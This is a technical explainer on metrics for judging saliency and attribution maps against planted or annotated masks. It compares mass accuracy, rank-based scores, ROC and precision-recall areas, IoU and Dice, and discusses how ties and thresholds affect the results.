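Arras and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers. A few very high scores outside the mask can distort the sum but take up only a few places in a ranking. Grad-CAM is the exception, probably because its enlarged maps are too smooth to have isolated spikes and its mass accuracy is already close to zero on most images.

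Some of the variation in scores comes from the model, not the metric. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions that the network answered with a probability above 0.99999, the standard deviation of LRP's scores fell from 0.17 to 0.09 and their mean rose from 0.85 to 0.90. The gradient's standard deviation barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.34. Much of LRP's variation therefore seems to come from questions the network answered with lower probability, while the gradient's scores vary widely even when that probability is very high.

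In a small study of 100 images, a standard deviation of 0.35 gives the mean score a standard error of 0.035, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods could easily be chance unless the study compares them image by image. The mean can also understate a method's typical score. For Integrated Gradients, the mean is 0.71 but the median is 0.81, because a minority of very bad maps pulls the mean down.

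### What score should a correct map get?

If the model uses only the pixels inside the mask, the score should be 1. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with random labels and a planted manipulation, such as a watermark, a blurred area or a change in brightness. Because the labels were random, the roughly 70 networks that passed 95 percent test accuracy must have used the manipulation, so their attribution percentage should be close to 1 however large the manipulated region is. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent on regions that covered 40 percent of the image on average. An uninformative map would average 40 percent on those regions, so SHAP beat it by only 29 percentage points.

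The target is lower when the original picture is also informative. As before, r is the probability that an image keeps its original label, here at least 0.5. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each contributor credit for what it adds, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. The two contributors here are the manipulated region and the rest of the picture, and the credit to divide is the increase in accuracy from 50 percent (guessing) to 100 percent (a perfect classifier).

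If the region joins first, it adds 0.5. If it joins second, it adds 1 − a, where a is the accuracy that the classifier reaches with the rest of the picture alone. The region's share of the credit is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.5 + (1-a)\right]}{0.5} = 1.5 - a \;\geq\; 1.5 - r,$$

because a cannot exceed r. With r = 0.8, any attribution percentage from 0.7 to 1 is compatible with a correct map. With r = 1, the range starts at 0.5. In the experiments, SHAP's share for watermarks clearly fell as r rose. The gradient followed the predicted range only for images that contained the watermark, and for other manipulations even SHAP showed no such trend. The calculation depends on accepting the Shapley value as the right way to divide credit, which is debatable, but it does show why a score of 0.7 isn't always worse than a score of 1.

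A score can also be low because the model uses the background. Lee and colleagues built two datasets by placing geometric shapes and pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. Every combination of shape and background was equally common in one dataset, while certain shapes appeared more often on certain backgrounds in the other. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on each dataset and scored three saliency methods: DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline image), Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients.

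On the balanced dataset, the convolutional network's maps had 94 to 96 percent of their relevance inside the mask. On the imbalanced dataset, this dropped to 50 to 53 percent. The maps may have been accurate in both cases, since the network trained on the imbalanced dataset had learned to rely on the background.

The transformer's results are harder to interpret. Its maps had only 68 to 71 percent of their score inside the mask, even on the balanced dataset. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because transformers, unlike convolutional networks, have no built-in preference for local patterns and can draw on any patch of the image. But the transformer was also only 82 percent accurate, so it may have been using more than the masked shape.

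Researchers still use the score. *READ* applies it to video as the share of positive relevance inside the boxes around hands and objects. For all three network sizes tested, MambaLRP, a version of LRP, had its peak inside the boxes more often, while the paper's new method put a larger share of its relevance there. A fixed map that highlights the centre of the frame also did quite well, because people tend to film objects near the centre.

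### Mosaics as masks

Another way to get a mask is to combine several photographs into a mosaic. The experimenter asks for a map of one class, and the mask is the cell (or cells) with a picture of that class. Nobody has to draw outlines, and the mask fraction is the same for every image. Highlighting the centre can raise a map's score on ordinary photographs but not on a mosaic, because the mosaic's cells meet there.

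In the grid pointing game, each class appears only once in the mosaic. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls in the target cell, not the location of the peak, as the name might suggest. An uninformative map would score 0.25 on a 2 by 2 mosaic.

The Focus score, which Arias-Duart and colleagues introduced, uses the same ratio on a mosaic of two pictures of the target class and two of other classes, so an uninformative map would get 0.5. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested this score on mosaics they expected to be easy (tabby cats and sports cars), mosaics they expected to be hard (Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs), and 10,000 mosaics covering all ImageNet classes. Scores were much lower for the dogs than for the cats and cars.

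The main weakness of mosaics is that the score relies on evidence for a class occurring only in pictures of that class. If two breeds have the same coat, as the mountain dogs do, the fur of the wrong dog may be real evidence for the right breed, and a correct map would highlight both dogs.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele addressed this problem in 2022 by changing the model so that each cell has its own classifier head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. In the DiPart version, the network still computes features for the whole mosaic, but each head receives only the features from its own cell. A little information can still leak across the borders, because features near the edge of a cell also depend on pixels in neighboring cells. In DiFull, the network processes every cell separately, so pixels in other cells cannot influence a cell's output.

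In DiFull, any relevance outside the target cell is certainly wrong, which is a stronger guarantee than with most planted masks. But the test is very easy for some methods. The derivative of an output with respect to a pixel it doesn't depend on is exactly zero, so the plain gradient gets a perfect score by construction. The model being tested is also no longer the one people use. DiFull is therefore useful for exposing methods that mark irrelevant pixels, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

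Fresz and colleagues also checked whether different mosaics rank attribution methods in the same order. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. The Focus score's rankings were fairly stable for ResNet50, with an alpha of 0.88 on the cats and cars and 0.71 on ImageNet, but rather unstable for VGG11, where alpha stayed below 0.6.

Further scores also include negative values. One of them, called sensitivity or recall, is the positive relevance in the target cells divided by the sum of the positive and absolute negative relevance there. It doesn't measure how much of the target the map covers, although its name could suggest that. A map whose only nonzero pixel is a positive one in a target cell would get a perfect sensitivity and Focus score.

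### Should a score reward coverage?

None of these scores measures how much of the mask the map covers. Arras and colleagues defend this by arguing that a classifier may recognize an object by only part of it, such as a corner, which is also an argument for the pointing game. They require only that most of the relevance lie on the object.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) offer some practical support in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. They trained classifiers both to be accurate and to produce maps that fit hand-drawn boxes. One method penalizes every difference between the map and the box, which pushes the map towards an even score across the whole box, including any background in it. Another maximizes the energy-based score, which lets the model use any helpful features inside the box. Models trained with the second method focused more on the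 object itself, even though they had only boxes to learn from. This is a good reason not to demand full coverage of a loose box. It is weaker evidence about planted masks, which usually fit the signal closely, and it concerns what models learn to use, not whether a given map is correct.

One argument against ignoring coverage is that, as Fresz and colleagues point out, a method that always marks a single pixel could score perfectly without helping the user. One reply is that the pixel would still have to be inside the mask, and that a method that reliably finds such a pixel must reflect something about the model. But the pointing game tests only that, and the purpose of using the whole map was to learn more.

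A more serious problem is that a map can score perfectly while missing parts of the mask that the task requires. In the XOR problem of XAI-TRIS, neither tetromino is informative alone, so an accurate model must use both. A map that puts all its relevance on the T and none on the L is incomplete, yet its mass accuracy is 1. A map that marks only one of the two objects in a CLEVR-XAI question about whether they have the same colour also gets a score of 1.

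The argument from corners shows that a model may need only part of an object, but in these tasks the experimenter knows that the model needs something from each object. A fair score would therefore require a map to mark both shapes, but not to fill either. This needs no new metric, because one can compute the share for each shape separately and report the smaller one. A map that splits all its relevance evenly between the T and the L would get 0.5, the highest possible value, and a map that misses the L would get 0.

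## How do scores based on the ranking of pixels work?

Ranking scores use only the order of the pixels, so a few extreme values cannot dominate them as they can dominate mass accuracy.

### Rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues proposed rank accuracy together with mass accuracy. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort all N pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Keep the first K, where K is the number of pixels in the mask.
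3. Count how many of these lie in the mask M.
4. Divide the count by K.

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{top}_K \cap M|}{K}$$

In the example, K = 16. The sixteen highest pixels of map B are exactly the mask pixels, so its rank accuracy is 1.0. The top sixteen in map C are the stray pixel, twelve mask pixels and the three faint pixels outside, which gives 12/16 = 0.75. The top sixteen in map A are the spike and the fifteen specks, which gives 1/16 = 0.0625.

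Map A scores very low even though 83 percent of its relevance is inside the mask, because all of that relevance sits on one pixel, which can fill only one of the sixteen places. The other fifteen mask pixels have a relevance of 0, so they rank below the specks, which have a relevance of 0.4, about 1 percent of the spike's value. The specks therefore fill the remaining fifteen places, although someone looking at a colour overlay of map A might not notice them.

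Rank accuracy is both a precision and a recall, because the selection and the mask each contain K pixels. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues call the score "precision" and rank the pixels by absolute value. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) select the top points in the same way but report IoU, which here depends only on rank accuracy.

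A map gets a perfect rank accuracy only if every mask pixel outranks every pixel outside the mask, even though Arras and colleagues did not want their scores to require full coverage. Suppose a network recognizes the planted square by four of its pixels, and a correct map marks those four and has only faint random noise elsewhere. Noise pixels fill the other twelve of the top sixteen places, and on average 1.5 of them land in the mask, so the map scores about 0.34. Clark and colleagues added mass accuracy to their benchmark partly because it doesn't penalize a map for leaving out mask pixels that the model may not use.

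Requiring full coverage is useful when the model needs the whole mask. In the XOR problem, a map that marks only the T, with faint noise elsewhere, would have a rank accuracy only slightly above 0.5, even though its mass accuracy would be close to 1.

### Top-k intersection

Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored pixels that lie in the mask, where the experimenter picks k in advance and uses it for every image. Quantus credits it to *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (2021), which is about networks that estimate where a photograph was taken. With k = 1 it is the pointing game, and with k = K it is rank accuracy. Here is what other values do to the three maps:

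| k | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 16 (= K) | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.031 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 |

If k is smaller than K, a map can get a perfect score by ranking just k mask pixels first, and the rest of the map doesn't matter. If k is larger than K, no map can score more than K/k, because the mask runs out of pixels. Map B is in perfect order and still gets only 0.5 at k = 32. (The ranges for A and C come from ties, which are discussed below.)

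This makes a fixed k a poor fit for masks of varying size. With k = 1,000, a perfect map would score 0.04 on the smallest single-object mask in CLEVR-XAI (40 pixels), while on the largest (2,040 pixels) a map could score 1 with only half of the object's pixels ranked correctly. An average over such images would largely reflect object size. A fixed k is fine if all masks are the same size, and a small k makes sense for checking whether the highest-ranked pixels are reliable.

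### Areas under two curves

A saliency map can be evaluated at every threshold instead of at one chosen cutoff. Mask pixels count as positives and all other pixels as negatives, and the threshold is lowered from the map's highest value to its lowest. At each threshold, the true positive rate is the share of mask pixels with values at or above it, and the false positive rate is the share of other pixels with values at or above it. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

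The area under this curve has a simple interpretation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen mask pixel outscores a randomly chosen outside pixel, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{ROC area} = \frac{1}{K(N-K)}\sum_{i \in M}\sum_{j \notin M}\left([R_i > R_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}[R_i = R_j]\right)$$

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The example has 16 × 84 = 1,344 pairs. In map A, the spike scores higher than all 84 pixels outside the mask, which adds 84 to the total. Each of the fifteen empty mask pixels scores lower than the fifteen specks and ties with the 69 empty pixels outside, which adds 34.5 because a tie counts as half. The total is 601.5, so the area is 0.448, slightly worse than the 0.5 that a map with the same score everywhere gets. Map B gets 1.0 and map C gets 0.860.

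Average precision uses the same thresholds but combines precision and recall. It adds up the precision at each threshold t, weighted by how much recall has risen since the previous, higher threshold:

$$\text{average precision} = \sum_{t} (\text{recall}_t - \text{recall}_{t-1}) \cdot \text{precision}_t$$

Average precision is one way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. Map A gets 0.213, map B 1.0 and map C 0.732. A map with the same score everywhere would get 0.16, the mask fraction. Map A does slightly better than this uniform map on average precision but slightly worse on ROC area, because average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where A has its one good pixel.

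The two areas can differ much more when the mask is small. The average single-object mask in CLEVR-XAI covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels. If a map ranks another object of the same size first, the correct object second and the background last, with no ties, then only 428 of the 15,956 pixels outside the mask outrank those inside it. The ROC area is therefore a near-perfect 0.973, but the average precision is about 0.31 and the rank accuracy is 0.

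The ROC area is high because the false positive rate divides the mistakes by the large number of outside pixels, most of which are easy background. Precision divides by the number of pixels selected so far, so 428 wrong pixels at the top of the ranking lower it a lot. xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, the user guide to a package for time series, recommends the precision-recall area for small masks because it is more sensitive than the ROC area in that case. dtaianomaly's *Area Under The Curve (AUC)* also recommends it for anomaly detection, where positives are rare too.

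### Only the order counts

All of these scores stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the pooled map, such as taking the square root of every pixel or dividing by the maximum. Adding 1 to every pixel of map C, which sharply lowered its mass accuracy, leaves its rank accuracy at 0.75. The code that Arras published, *Code to evaluate XAI explanation methods*, can pool the channels by taking either the length of the vector formed by a pixel's three colour values or the square of that length. These two rules can give different mass accuracies but, apart from ties, must give the same rank accuracy.

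Taking absolute values, clipping, rounding, and blurring can all change the ranking. Taking absolute values is not an increasing transformation, so it can move the most negative pixel to the top. Clipping and rounding merge different values into ties, and blurring mixes neighboring pixels.

Because only the order of the pixels counts, a tiny change in the map can change the score a lot. If the forty outside pixels in map B scored 1.99 instead of 1, its rank accuracy would still be 1.0, although the map would barely distinguish them from the mask. If they scored 2.01, they would fill all sixteen top places, so the rank accuracy would drop to 0 and the ROC area would fall from 1.0 to 0.524. Mass accuracy would fall only from 0.287 to 0.285, which seems more sensible for a change of 0.02.

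Ranking can also hide large differences between maps. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) draws a single smooth outline around the region a network needs and compares this method with four others on 100 COCO photographs with annotated objects. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the five methods' rank accuracies range only from 0.430 to 0.478, but their mass accuracies range from 0.418 to 0.602.

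For DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, the outline method has by far the highest mass accuracy, 0.652 compared with 0.484 for Integrated Gradients. But Integrated Gradients has slightly higher rank accuracy, 0.492 compared with 0.481. One likely reason is that the outline method gives almost no score to anything outside its outline. This keeps the total score outside the mask low, but rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels' scores, not on their size.

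### Ties

Arras and colleagues' definition of rank accuracy assumes that no two of the top pixels have the same score. Many maps violate this assumption because LIME gives uniform scores within patches, and Grad-CAM and some pooling rules produce zeros. Ties affect rank accuracy only if the pixels ranked K and K + 1 have the same score, because the software must then choose which of the tied pixels to keep. With zeros, this happens when fewer than K pixels have a positive score, which is most likely for large masks and sparse maps.

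Removing the fifteen specks from map A should improve it, since all remaining relevance is then inside the mask, and mass accuracy rises from 0.833 to 1. But the top 16 pixels are now the spike and any fifteen of the 99 pixels that score 0. Rank accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 0.0625, its value before the specks were removed, to 1, depending on how many of the fifteen pixels the software picks from inside the mask. Since all 99 pixels have the same score, that choice is arbitrary.

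The choice may depend on where the pixels are in the image. Arras's code flattens the map into a list, sorts it in ascending order with the Python library NumPy and reverses the result. NumPy's default sort doesn't guarantee any order for equal values. If it left them in their original order, reversing the list would rank pixels with equal values starting from the bottom right of the image. The map without specks would then score 0.0625 if the square were at least two rows above the bottom edge. If the square were in the bottom right corner, with the spike in its top row, the same map would score 9/16, or about 0.56.

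A better rule is to average over all ways of breaking the tie. Let t be the score of the pixel in place K. If a pixels score above t, h of them in the mask, and T pixels score exactly t, g of them in the mask, then

$$\text{expected rank accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\left(h + (K-a)\,\frac{g}{T}\right)$$

For map A without its specks, this gives (1 + 15 × 15/99)/16 = 0.205. The score no longer depends on the sorting routine or on where the square is, but it is still low for a map with no misplaced relevance. A study could also report how many of the top K places it filled from a tie.

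The ROC area needs no such correction because it counts each tie as half. It is 0.531 for the map without specks. Average precision is also well defined if all tied pixels cross the threshold together, as in the formula above.

### What current software does

Quantus includes rank accuracy, top-k intersection and the ROC area. When it computes the ROC area, it keeps the signs of pixel values by default, so negative pixels rank below zeros. By default, it also divides the map by its maximum, which doesn't affect the order.

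Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* contains stored results, apparently from 2022 or earlier, for gradient maps of 20 photographs. The top-k scores range from 0.001 to 0.997 and are all multiples of 0.001, which fits k = 1,000. For the photograph with the lowest score, the map has 0.14 percent of its relevance on the object and a ROC area of 0.498. If the object's pixels have about average relevance, as that area suggests, the object covers about 70 of the 50,176 pixels, and even a perfect map could not have scored more than about 0.07. Quantus has an optional setting that accounts for mask size.

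The stored rank accuracies in the same tutorial are clearly wrong. All 20 photographs have the same score, 2/50,176, or about 0.00004. The code may have treated the mask's two values, 0 and 1, as the positions of two pixels and divided by the number of pixels in the whole image, which would explain the score. Scoring a map identical to the mask, which should give 1, would have caught the error.

PyTorch Geometric, a library for neural networks on graphs, offers the ROC area, as well as precision and recall at a fixed threshold (0.5 by default). Unlike the "precision" in XAI-TRIS, this precision and recall can change when the map is rescaled.

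*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) applies planted masks to time series. The package adds a distinctive pattern, such as a short pulse, to a noisy signal, records its position as the mask and scores attributions against it. Its metrics include rank accuracy and both areas. To find the top K positions, it uses a NumPy routine that splits the list into two groups without fully sorting it, and it has no rule for ties either.

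Baer writes that users can normalize both areas to remove the effect of how common mask positions are. In the code in xaitimesynth's *Metrics*, only the precision-recall formula contains the mask fraction p:

$$\text{ROC: } \frac{\text{area} - 0.5}{0.5} \qquad\qquad \text{precision-recall: } \frac{\text{area} - p}{1 - p}$$

This is reasonable because a blank map has a ROC area of 0.5 for any mask size. Both formulas should convert a blank map's score to 0 and a perfect map's score to 1.

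Ties distort the precision-recall area, however. The package keeps the highest precision at each level of recall and connects the points with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0, instead of using the average precision formula above. A blank map has only one other point, a precision of p at a recall of 1, so its area is (1 + p)/2. Rescaling turns this into 0.5 for every p, whereas the blank map's rescaled ROC area is 0.

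Sparse maps benefit in the same way. By this calculation, map A's precision-recall area is 0.606 instead of 0.213, because the straight line runs from the spike to the end of the curve and passes over the fifteen specks. Map C's area rises from 0.732 to 0.857. The difference is small for long maps without ties, but the step-by-step formula is the better choice for comparing sparse maps with dense ones.

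## What do IoU and other shape-matching scores reward?

Intersection-over-union (IoU) treats a saliency map as a highlighted region and measures how well that region coincides with the mask. The experimenter picks a threshold, keeps the set S of all pixels that score at least that much, and divides its overlap with the mask M by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|S \cup M|}$$

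Missing mask pixels and extra outside pixels both lower the score, which is 1 only if the region and the mask are identical.

Suppose the threshold is half of each map's maximum. Map A keeps only its spike, so its IoU is 1/16 = 0.0625. Map B keeps all 16 mask pixels and the 40 outside pixels, so its IoU is 16/56 = 0.286. Map C keeps 12 mask pixels and the stray pixel. The union is the 16 mask pixels plus the stray pixel, so its IoU is 12/17 = 0.706.

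### Dice and pixel accuracy

The Dice score divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two areas:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|S \cap M|}{|S| + |M|} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

The Dice score equals the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so some papers call it pixel F1. The three maps get Dice scores of 0.118, 0.444 and 0.828. Dice rises whenever IoU rises, so the two scores rank maps of the same image in the same order, but their averages over several images can rank methods differently. For example, a method with an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images has a lower mean IoU than a method with 0.1 and 1.0 (0.5 vs. 0.55), but a higher mean Dice score (0.667 vs. 0.591).

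Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels on which the region and the mask agree, including pixels outside both. Counting those outside pixels makes the score nearly useless for small masks. In the example image, an empty region scores 0.84 because it agrees with the mask on all 84 pixels outside the mask. Map A scores only slightly higher, at 0.85, and map B scores only 0.60 although it covers the whole square. For the average single-object mask in CLEVR-XAI, an empty region would score 0.974.

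Photographs with larger objects have the same problem to a lesser degree. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, scored six attribution methods against object outlines. For ResNet101, mean IoU ranged from 0.021 to 0.162, an almost eightfold difference, while pixel accuracy ranged only from 0.629 to 0.658. The methods' ranking can also depend on which score is used. For EfficientNet, the paper's own method, ERIG, has the highest IoU but only the third-highest pixel accuracy.

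### Where to put the threshold

A small change in the threshold can alter the maps' ranking. At 0.6 of the maximum instead of half, map B loses its forty outside pixels, so its IoU rises from 0.286 to 1.0 and it overtakes C. Above two thirds of the maximum, C keeps only the stray pixel and its IoU drops to 0. The choice between "at least" and "more than" can also matter. B's outside pixels score exactly half of its maximum, so keeping only pixels above the threshold would give B an IoU of 1.0 even at one half.

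Here is what several rules do to the three maps:

| Pixels kept | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 of the maximum | 0.0625 | 0.286 | 0.706 |
| at least 0.6 of the maximum | 0.0625 | 1.0 | 0.706 |
| at least 0.7 of the maximum | 0.0625 | 1.0 | 0 |
| at least the map's mean | 0.032 | 0.286 | 0.706 |
| at least 1.5 times the mean | 0.0625 | 1.0 | 0.706 |
| highest pixels holding 80 percent of the total score | 0.0625 | 0.286 | 0.706 |
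| the 16 highest pixels | 0.032 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| best threshold above the map's minimum | 0.0625 | 1.0 | 0.706 |

A fraction of the maximum is the simplest threshold, but it depends on one pixel. If C's stray pixel scored 30, it would be the only pixel to pass a threshold of half the maximum. The mean is less sensitive to a single value, but A's mean is so low (0.36) that all fifteen specks would pass a threshold set there. A quantile keeps a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 10 percent, so extreme values can't shrink the region. But if it keeps 10 pixels and the mask has 16, no map can score above 10/16.

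#### Tuning the threshold

Many researchers tune the threshold on images they don't use for the final score. Fong and Vedaldi did this in 2017 for three types of threshold rule, based on value, share of total saliency and multiples of the mean. They then compared boxes around the resulting regions with ImageNet's object boxes. Their own method did best with value thresholds, and Excitation Backprop did best with the other two. So the ranking of methods depended on the type of rule, even after tuning.

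Two later papers used parts of this procedure. *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (2018) used only multiples of the mean and tuned the multiplier on 1,000 training images. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) searched a grid of values for each of three rules, but replaced the share of the total score with a fixed percentage of pixels. A variant of the paper's own method had the lowest or tied-lowest error under every rule, which is more convincing than a win under one.

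A tuned threshold can still be wrong for individual images. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) draws boxes around objects in radar images. In one example, a threshold of 45 percent of the maximum worked well, while 30 percent included too much background and a higher threshold cut off part of the object. On other images, a different threshold worked best.

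#### Using many thresholds

Another option is to report the best IoU over all thresholds. Choosing the best threshold separately for each image always gives a score at least as high as choosing one for the whole dataset. The lowest threshold needs to be excluded because it keeps the entire image, whatever the map shows. For map A, keeping the entire image gives an IoU of 0.16, which is higher than the IoU at any other threshold.

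Myana and colleagues instead scaled each map from 0 to 1 and averaged IoU over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. Map B scores 0.624, C scores 0.483 and A scores 0.0625. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of a single threshold, but it favors maps with many pixels close to the maximum. A map with a few extreme values has almost no pixels above most of the 19 thresholds, even if its pixels are ranked perfectly.

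This may explain some of the differences in that experiment. IDGI had the lowest IoU on ResNet101, 0.021. It is a variant of Integrated Gradients that weights pixels by the square of their gradient, which exaggerates extreme values. But when the researchers revealed the image's pixels in the order of each map and tracked the network's confidence, IDGI scored 0.492 and ERIG 0.489, so IDGI's pixel order was useful to the network. That test doesn't measure overlap with the object, so it can't show how much of the gap in IoU comes from the thresholds. Average precision on the same maps would be a better check, because it depends only on the pixel order.

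### Giving the region the size of the mask

The threshold disappears if the region must have exactly as many pixels as the mask. Let r be rank accuracy, the share of the K highest pixels that lie in the mask. The overlap is then rK pixels, and the union is K + K − rK, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{rK}{2K - rK} = \frac{r}{2 - r}$$

Map C has r = 0.75, which gives an IoU of 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The Dice score equals r. Size-matched IoU therefore adds no information about a single map beyond rank accuracy, and it has the same problem with ties. It does look lower, since an r of 0.5 becomes an IoU of 0.33.

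The formula works only if the region has K pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such evaluations, defines IoU on the top k attributions without requiring k to equal the mask size K. If k is half of K, even a perfect map scores 0.5.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the size-matched version in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* so that the choice of threshold would not affect the region's size. Their data are simulated voltage waveforms with 15 types of disturbance, such as short spikes, voltage sags and lasting harmonics. The simulation adds the disturbance to a clean wave, so the mask is the set of time points where the added part exceeds a small tolerance.

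For eight of the 15 disturbance types, nearly every method had an IoU of about 0.997, because these disturbances cover almost the entire waveform and any region of the same size overlaps them almost completely. If a mask leaves out one of 640 time points, the lowest possible size-matched IoU is 638/640, or about 0.997. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the other seven types separately. On those, occlusion (covering part of the input and measuring the change in output) had the highest IoU of three methods, 0.300, but by far the lowest mass accuracy, 0.147. LIME had an IoU of 0.225 and a mass accuracy of 0.409. They explain that LIME can concentrate relevance inside a disturbance without matching its full duration.

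Occlusion's mean IoU of 0.300 implies a mean rank accuracy between 0.30 and about 0.46, but not an exact value. The mean rank accuracy is at least 0.30 because IoU never exceeds r. The upper limit comes from the curve r/(2 − r), which gets steeper as r grows, so a few very good maps raise the mean IoU more than the mean rank accuracy.

### Boxes

The box-based version of IoU comes from weakly supervised object localization, where a network learns from class labels alone and then has to find the object. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the procedure that the inventors of CAM used:

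1. Keep all pixels above 20 percent of the map's maximum.
2. Find the largest connected patch.
3. Draw the tightest box around it.
4. Count a success if the IoU between this box and the object's box is at least 0.5.

The score is the share of images that count as successes. Suppose the four mask pixels that map C misses are the corners of the square. The other twelve still span a 4 by 4 box. If the stray pixel is next to one of them, it stretches the box to 4 by 5, so the IoU is 16/20 = 0.8 and C succeeds.

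A box doesn't show whether the patch fills it. If diagonal neighbors count as connected, a diagonal line of four pixels across the planted square would have a box that matches the square exactly, although its pixel IoU would be 0.25. Boxes also work badly for planted signals with several parts. In the XOR problem of XAI-TRIS, the T and the L are far apart, so the largest patch of an accurate map covers only one of them, and a box around both would be mostly background.

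The cutoff of 0.5 also discards a lot of information. As *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out, IoUs of 1 percent and 49.9 percent both count as zero. One method in that paper had an IoU of only 73.1 percent on a set of bird photographs, but its success rate of 92.1 percent makes the problem look nearly solved.

#### The re-examination of 2020

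Early saliency maps for localization often highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head. Several methods after CAM tried to spread the map over the whole object, for example by hiding parts of the training images. Reported success rates on ImageNet with GoogLeNet rose from 58.7 percent for CAM in 2016 to 60.6 percent for Hide-and-Seek in 2017 and 63.0 percent for ACoL in 2018.

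The papers used different thresholds, though. Choe, Oh and colleagues found in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) that CAM used 20 percent of the maximum, CutMix used 15 percent, and another method searched for a good value. Some papers also described dividing the map by its maximum, while their code stretched it to run from 0 to 1, so the same percentage could mean different thresholds.

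Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five successors with the best single threshold for each method, network and dataset. They accepted the best-matching box from any connected patch, because the largest patch isn't always the right one, and averaged the success rates for IoU cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Where object outlines were available, they used average precision instead. Across three datasets and three networks, CAM had the highest overall average, 64.5, and the successors scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), the earlier conference version, used slightly different metrics and found that the best successor beat CAM by 0.2 points.

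A fixed threshold can make comparisons between saliency maps misleading. In a photograph of a duck, CAM's map peaks on the face, while the maps from Hide-and-Seek and ACoL extend over the body. The broader maps can appear better at a fixed threshold, but the boxes are about equally good when each map is given its best threshold. Lowering CAM's threshold had much the same effect on the box as using one of the newer methods.

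In the retest, Choe and colleagues changed more than the thresholds. They also gave every method the same number of annotated images for tuning and the same training time, and they stopped counting classification errors as localization errors. The lost progress therefore can't all be attributed to thresholds. Picking the best threshold on the test images requires the true boxes, so the resulting scores are useful for comparing maps but higher than a user would get.

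Their average precision also differs from the per-image version. It ranks the pixels from all images of a class together to produce one curve, so rescaling a single map can change the result.

### When the model uses only part of the mask

IoU is a suitable score only if a correct map should fill the mask. Suppose again that a network uses only four of the planted square's 16 pixels to recognize it. A map that marks exactly these four has a mass accuracy of 1, but its IoU is 4/16 = 0.25 and its Dice score is 0.4. A worse map that fills the square and also marks twelve outside pixels has an IoU of 16/28 = 0.57. In general, if the network uses a share s of the mask's pixels and the map marks exactly those pixels, the map's IoU is s.

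A better threshold can't fix this, and tuning the threshold on held-out images may even favor a low one that includes mask pixels the model didn't use. Size-matching forces the region to include twelve more pixels than the model used. The box-based version fails whenever the four pixels are together in one corner.

This trade-off occurred in the waveform experiment. Chen and colleagues first averaged the occlusion maps of five networks, then replaced the mean at each time point with a low quantile of the five values. Mass accuracy on the seven short disturbances rose from 0.147 to 0.193, while IoU fell from 0.299 to 0.273. They explain that the quantile keeps the core of a disturbance, where the networks agree, and suppresses its beginning and end. A larger share of the remaining relevance then falls inside the mask, but the fixed-size region has to include time points from elsewhere.

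Training has a similar effect. In the experiments of Rao and colleagues with hand-drawn boxes, penalizing every difference between the saliency map and the box gave the best IoU, and maximizing the share of relevance inside the box gave the highest share. When they enlarged the training boxes by up to 50 percent, the models penalized for every difference got clearly worse on both scores, while the others hardly changed.

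Requiring full coverage makes sense if the map is meant to outline an object, but a model rarely needs every pixel of a solid square.

### Comparing the values directly

Some scores avoid thresholds by treating the map and the mask as two lists of numbers, with 1 for each mask pixel and 0 for every other pixel. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} R_i}{\sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}$$

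Cosine similarity is 1 if all mask pixels have the same positive score and all others have 0. The squares in the denominator lower the score of a map with a few very high values, so map A gets only 0.250 although 83 percent of its relevance is inside the mask. A map that evenly marks a share s of the mask and nothing else gets √s, so the four-pixel map gets 0.5. Domeniconi and colleagues used cosine similarity on the *Where's Waldo?* pages as the reference for judging metrics that don't need a mask. This use assumes that an ideal map covers the whole shape evenly, but a network may need only the corners to recognize a triangle.

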